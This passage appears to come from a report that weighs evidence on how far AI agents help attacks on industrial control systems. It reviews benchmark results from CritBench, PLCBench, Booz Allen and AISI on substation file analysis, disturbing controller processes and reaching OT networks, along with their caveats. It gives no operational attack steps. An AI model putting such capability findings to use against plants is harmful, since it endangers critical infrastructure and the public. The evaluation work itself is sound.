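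Estimating uplift from these scores also requires a baseline for how often people would succeed without the model. A model with a 90% success rate adds little for an experienced engineer if that engineer would produce a successful plan 85% of the time with the same information. It could add a great deal for an office-network hacker if the hacker would otherwise succeed 5% of the time, provided that the hacker could use the plan. Sabin reports no comparison with either group.

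Repeated attempts could make even the weaker models useful. With a 36.2% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one successful plan in five attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.362)⁵ ≈ 89%

This assumes that attempts are independent, but a model might repeatedly succeed on the same third of the targets and always fail on the rest. The attacker would also have to recognise which of the five plans was good, and someone who knew enough to do that would need the model less. Otherwise, the attacker might discover the mistakes only by trying the plans.

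Frenos sells security to industrial operators, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. It also withheld the models' names, which makes its results harder to check, although it had a good reason not to tell attackers which models were best at this. But Thomas said the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software might have raised the scores. The study could therefore underestimate how well these models can plan, and it could also make a plan seem closer to an attack than it is.

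### Reading engineering files and network traffic

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) is more informative about one part of reconnaissance, making sense of technical material from inside an electricity company. Its 81 tasks are set in digital substations, the parts of a power grid where networked devices protect and control high-voltage equipment. In 30 tasks, the models analysed engineering files that described a substation's equipment and connections. In another 30, they analysed recordings of its network traffic. In the remaining 21, they had to interact with software that behaved like a substation device.

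The five models tested had overall scores ranging from 43.3% for GPT-5 nano to 86.4% for GPT-5.1. The researchers compared models that had only general computer tools with models that had tools built for industrial equipment.

| Model | Engineering files, general tools | Recorded traffic, general tools | Live interaction, general tools | Live interaction, special tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
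| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 23.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

With general tools, four of the five models did much worse when they had to interact with a device than when they had files to read. They could handle substation terminology but had trouble tracking what had happened and working out which parts of the device they could change. They also did worse at connecting information from several sources, the skill that matters most for the aggregation risk.

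The special tools removed most of the difficulty with live devices. Keppler and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 scored 98.1% with the tools, although they conclude that models still struggle with these tasks. People who understood substations built the tools, so this score partly reflects human expertise. An attacker without such tools would have to find or make them, perhaps with a model's help.

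The file and traffic tasks resemble what an intruder might do with stolen material, and the strongest models did them well. GPT-5.1 typically finished a run in 25 seconds for three cents. Nobody timed engineers on the same tasks, but a person is unlikely to work through many large technical files that fast. Newer models have overtaken those in the April study, so its scores probably underestimate what an attacker's best model could do by the end of 2026.

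But the models did not have to obtain the files, decide which were worth reading or check whether they still matched the substation. The file and traffic questions had definite answers that software could mark, such as the number of devices of a certain type in a file. A device count does not show how a change would affect the electricity supply, which an attacker would also want to know. The test covers only one family of substation technology, and its emulated devices may differ from commercial ones.

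### From access to a physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent that could already reach an industrial controller could produce a physical effect. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to computer simulations of industrial processes and instructed agents based on five models to disturb the processes in specified ways. An attempt counted as successful only if measurements, rather than the agent's own report, showed that the intended effect lasted for 30 seconds.

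| Result | Attempts | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got no usable data from the controller | 98 | 40.8% |
| It got data but changed nothing relevant to the process | 5 | 2.1% |
| It changed something relevant, but the intended effect did not last | 62 | 25.8% |
| The intended effect lasted | 75 | 31.3% |

In the 62 attempts that changed something relevant but fell short, the rest of the control program often counteracted the change, as it would in a plant. In 40 of these attempts, the process still became abnormal for a few seconds, which might have given an operator a problem to deal with.

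Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 produced a lasting effect in 38 of its 48 attempts (79%), while the other four models together did so in 37 of 192 (19%). At least one attempt produced a lasting effect on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process.

This study comes closer to testing reconnaissance than Frenos's does. Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a description of the process, an objective and some live readings, but withheld the control program and the information needed to connect the description to the particular controller. The agents had to discover what they needed by experiment. Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers used to need knowledge of a specific target in advance, and that capable agents can now recover some of it while they work.

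This result seriously challenges the view that process knowledge will keep protecting plants, but the experiment made that knowledge unusually easy to acquire. Each simulated process was small and had one controller. The agent could see how the process responded, nobody intervened, and the researchers reset everything before the next attempt. In a working plant, the same trial and error could set off alarms, prompt staff to disconnect the controller, or shut the process down before the agent had learned enough.

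The researchers also measured the effect of giving the agents more detailed readings from the process. The agents produced lasting effects in 38 of 90 attempts (42%) with limited readings and in 57 of 90 matching attempts (63%) with more detailed ones. The extra detail helped with the later work of controlling the process. It made no difference to getting data from the controllers, which the agents managed every time in both conditions. The comparison suggests that reconnaissance remains useful to an AI attacker even when it can experiment, though it doesn't measure how much AI helps someone gather information.

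Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports on a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models achieved every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment, which 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達*, identifies as a robotic arm in a factory-style setting.

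Booz Allen's result shows that AI agents can do more than make plans. It is less clear how often they would succeed elsewhere. If the models tried each scenario once, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Moving a robotic arm may also be easier than holding a treatment process in a state that its controls are designed to prevent. Booz Allen sells security services, so it too benefits from interest in the threat.

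AISI has tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes operational technology. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete the network. It got stuck on the office-technology sections, so its failure is little evidence of its ability with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. AISI gave the model initial access, and nobody was defending the network.

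Defenders have used similar agents to test their own protection. In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate cyber attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. However, its researchers had built some of the tools in advance, and PNNL (2026) says that the system worked with human guidance. PNNL also runs the simulated plant for CISA. The estimate therefore applies to rebuilding an attack with expert help, and an outsider who still had to learn about a plant could not expect to save as much time.

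*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, September 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Forescout had used Claude for a later stage of an attack on an industrial controller, and that the work took hours and ended up ruining the device.

### What a good plan leaves undone

An attacker needs accurate facts about a plant, a plan that fits those facts, and the ability to make the plant respond as intended. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the necessary facts, a 90% chance of turning them into a sound plan and a 30% chance of making that plan work, the overall chance of success is

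0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 5.4%

These invented probabilities illustrate how a model can score well on planning while an attack remains unlikely to succeed. Perfect planning would raise the overall chance of success only to 6%, but doubling the chance of getting the right facts would raise it to 10.8%. Better planning could also make reconnaissance more important, because an attacker gains more from finding information when the model can use it well.

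The stages of a real attack can overlap. An agent that can observe the results of its actions may find a missing fact or fix a poor plan, as some did in PLCBench. This could make up for weak earlier research, but only after the attacker has reached the equipment, and with a greater risk of detection.

A saboteur who does not care what breaks might be satisfied with a ruined controller or a brief disturbance that PLCBench recorded as a failure. Tests that require a precise and lasting effect can therefore underestimate the danger from crude attacks, even though planning tests make sophisticated attacks look easier than they are.
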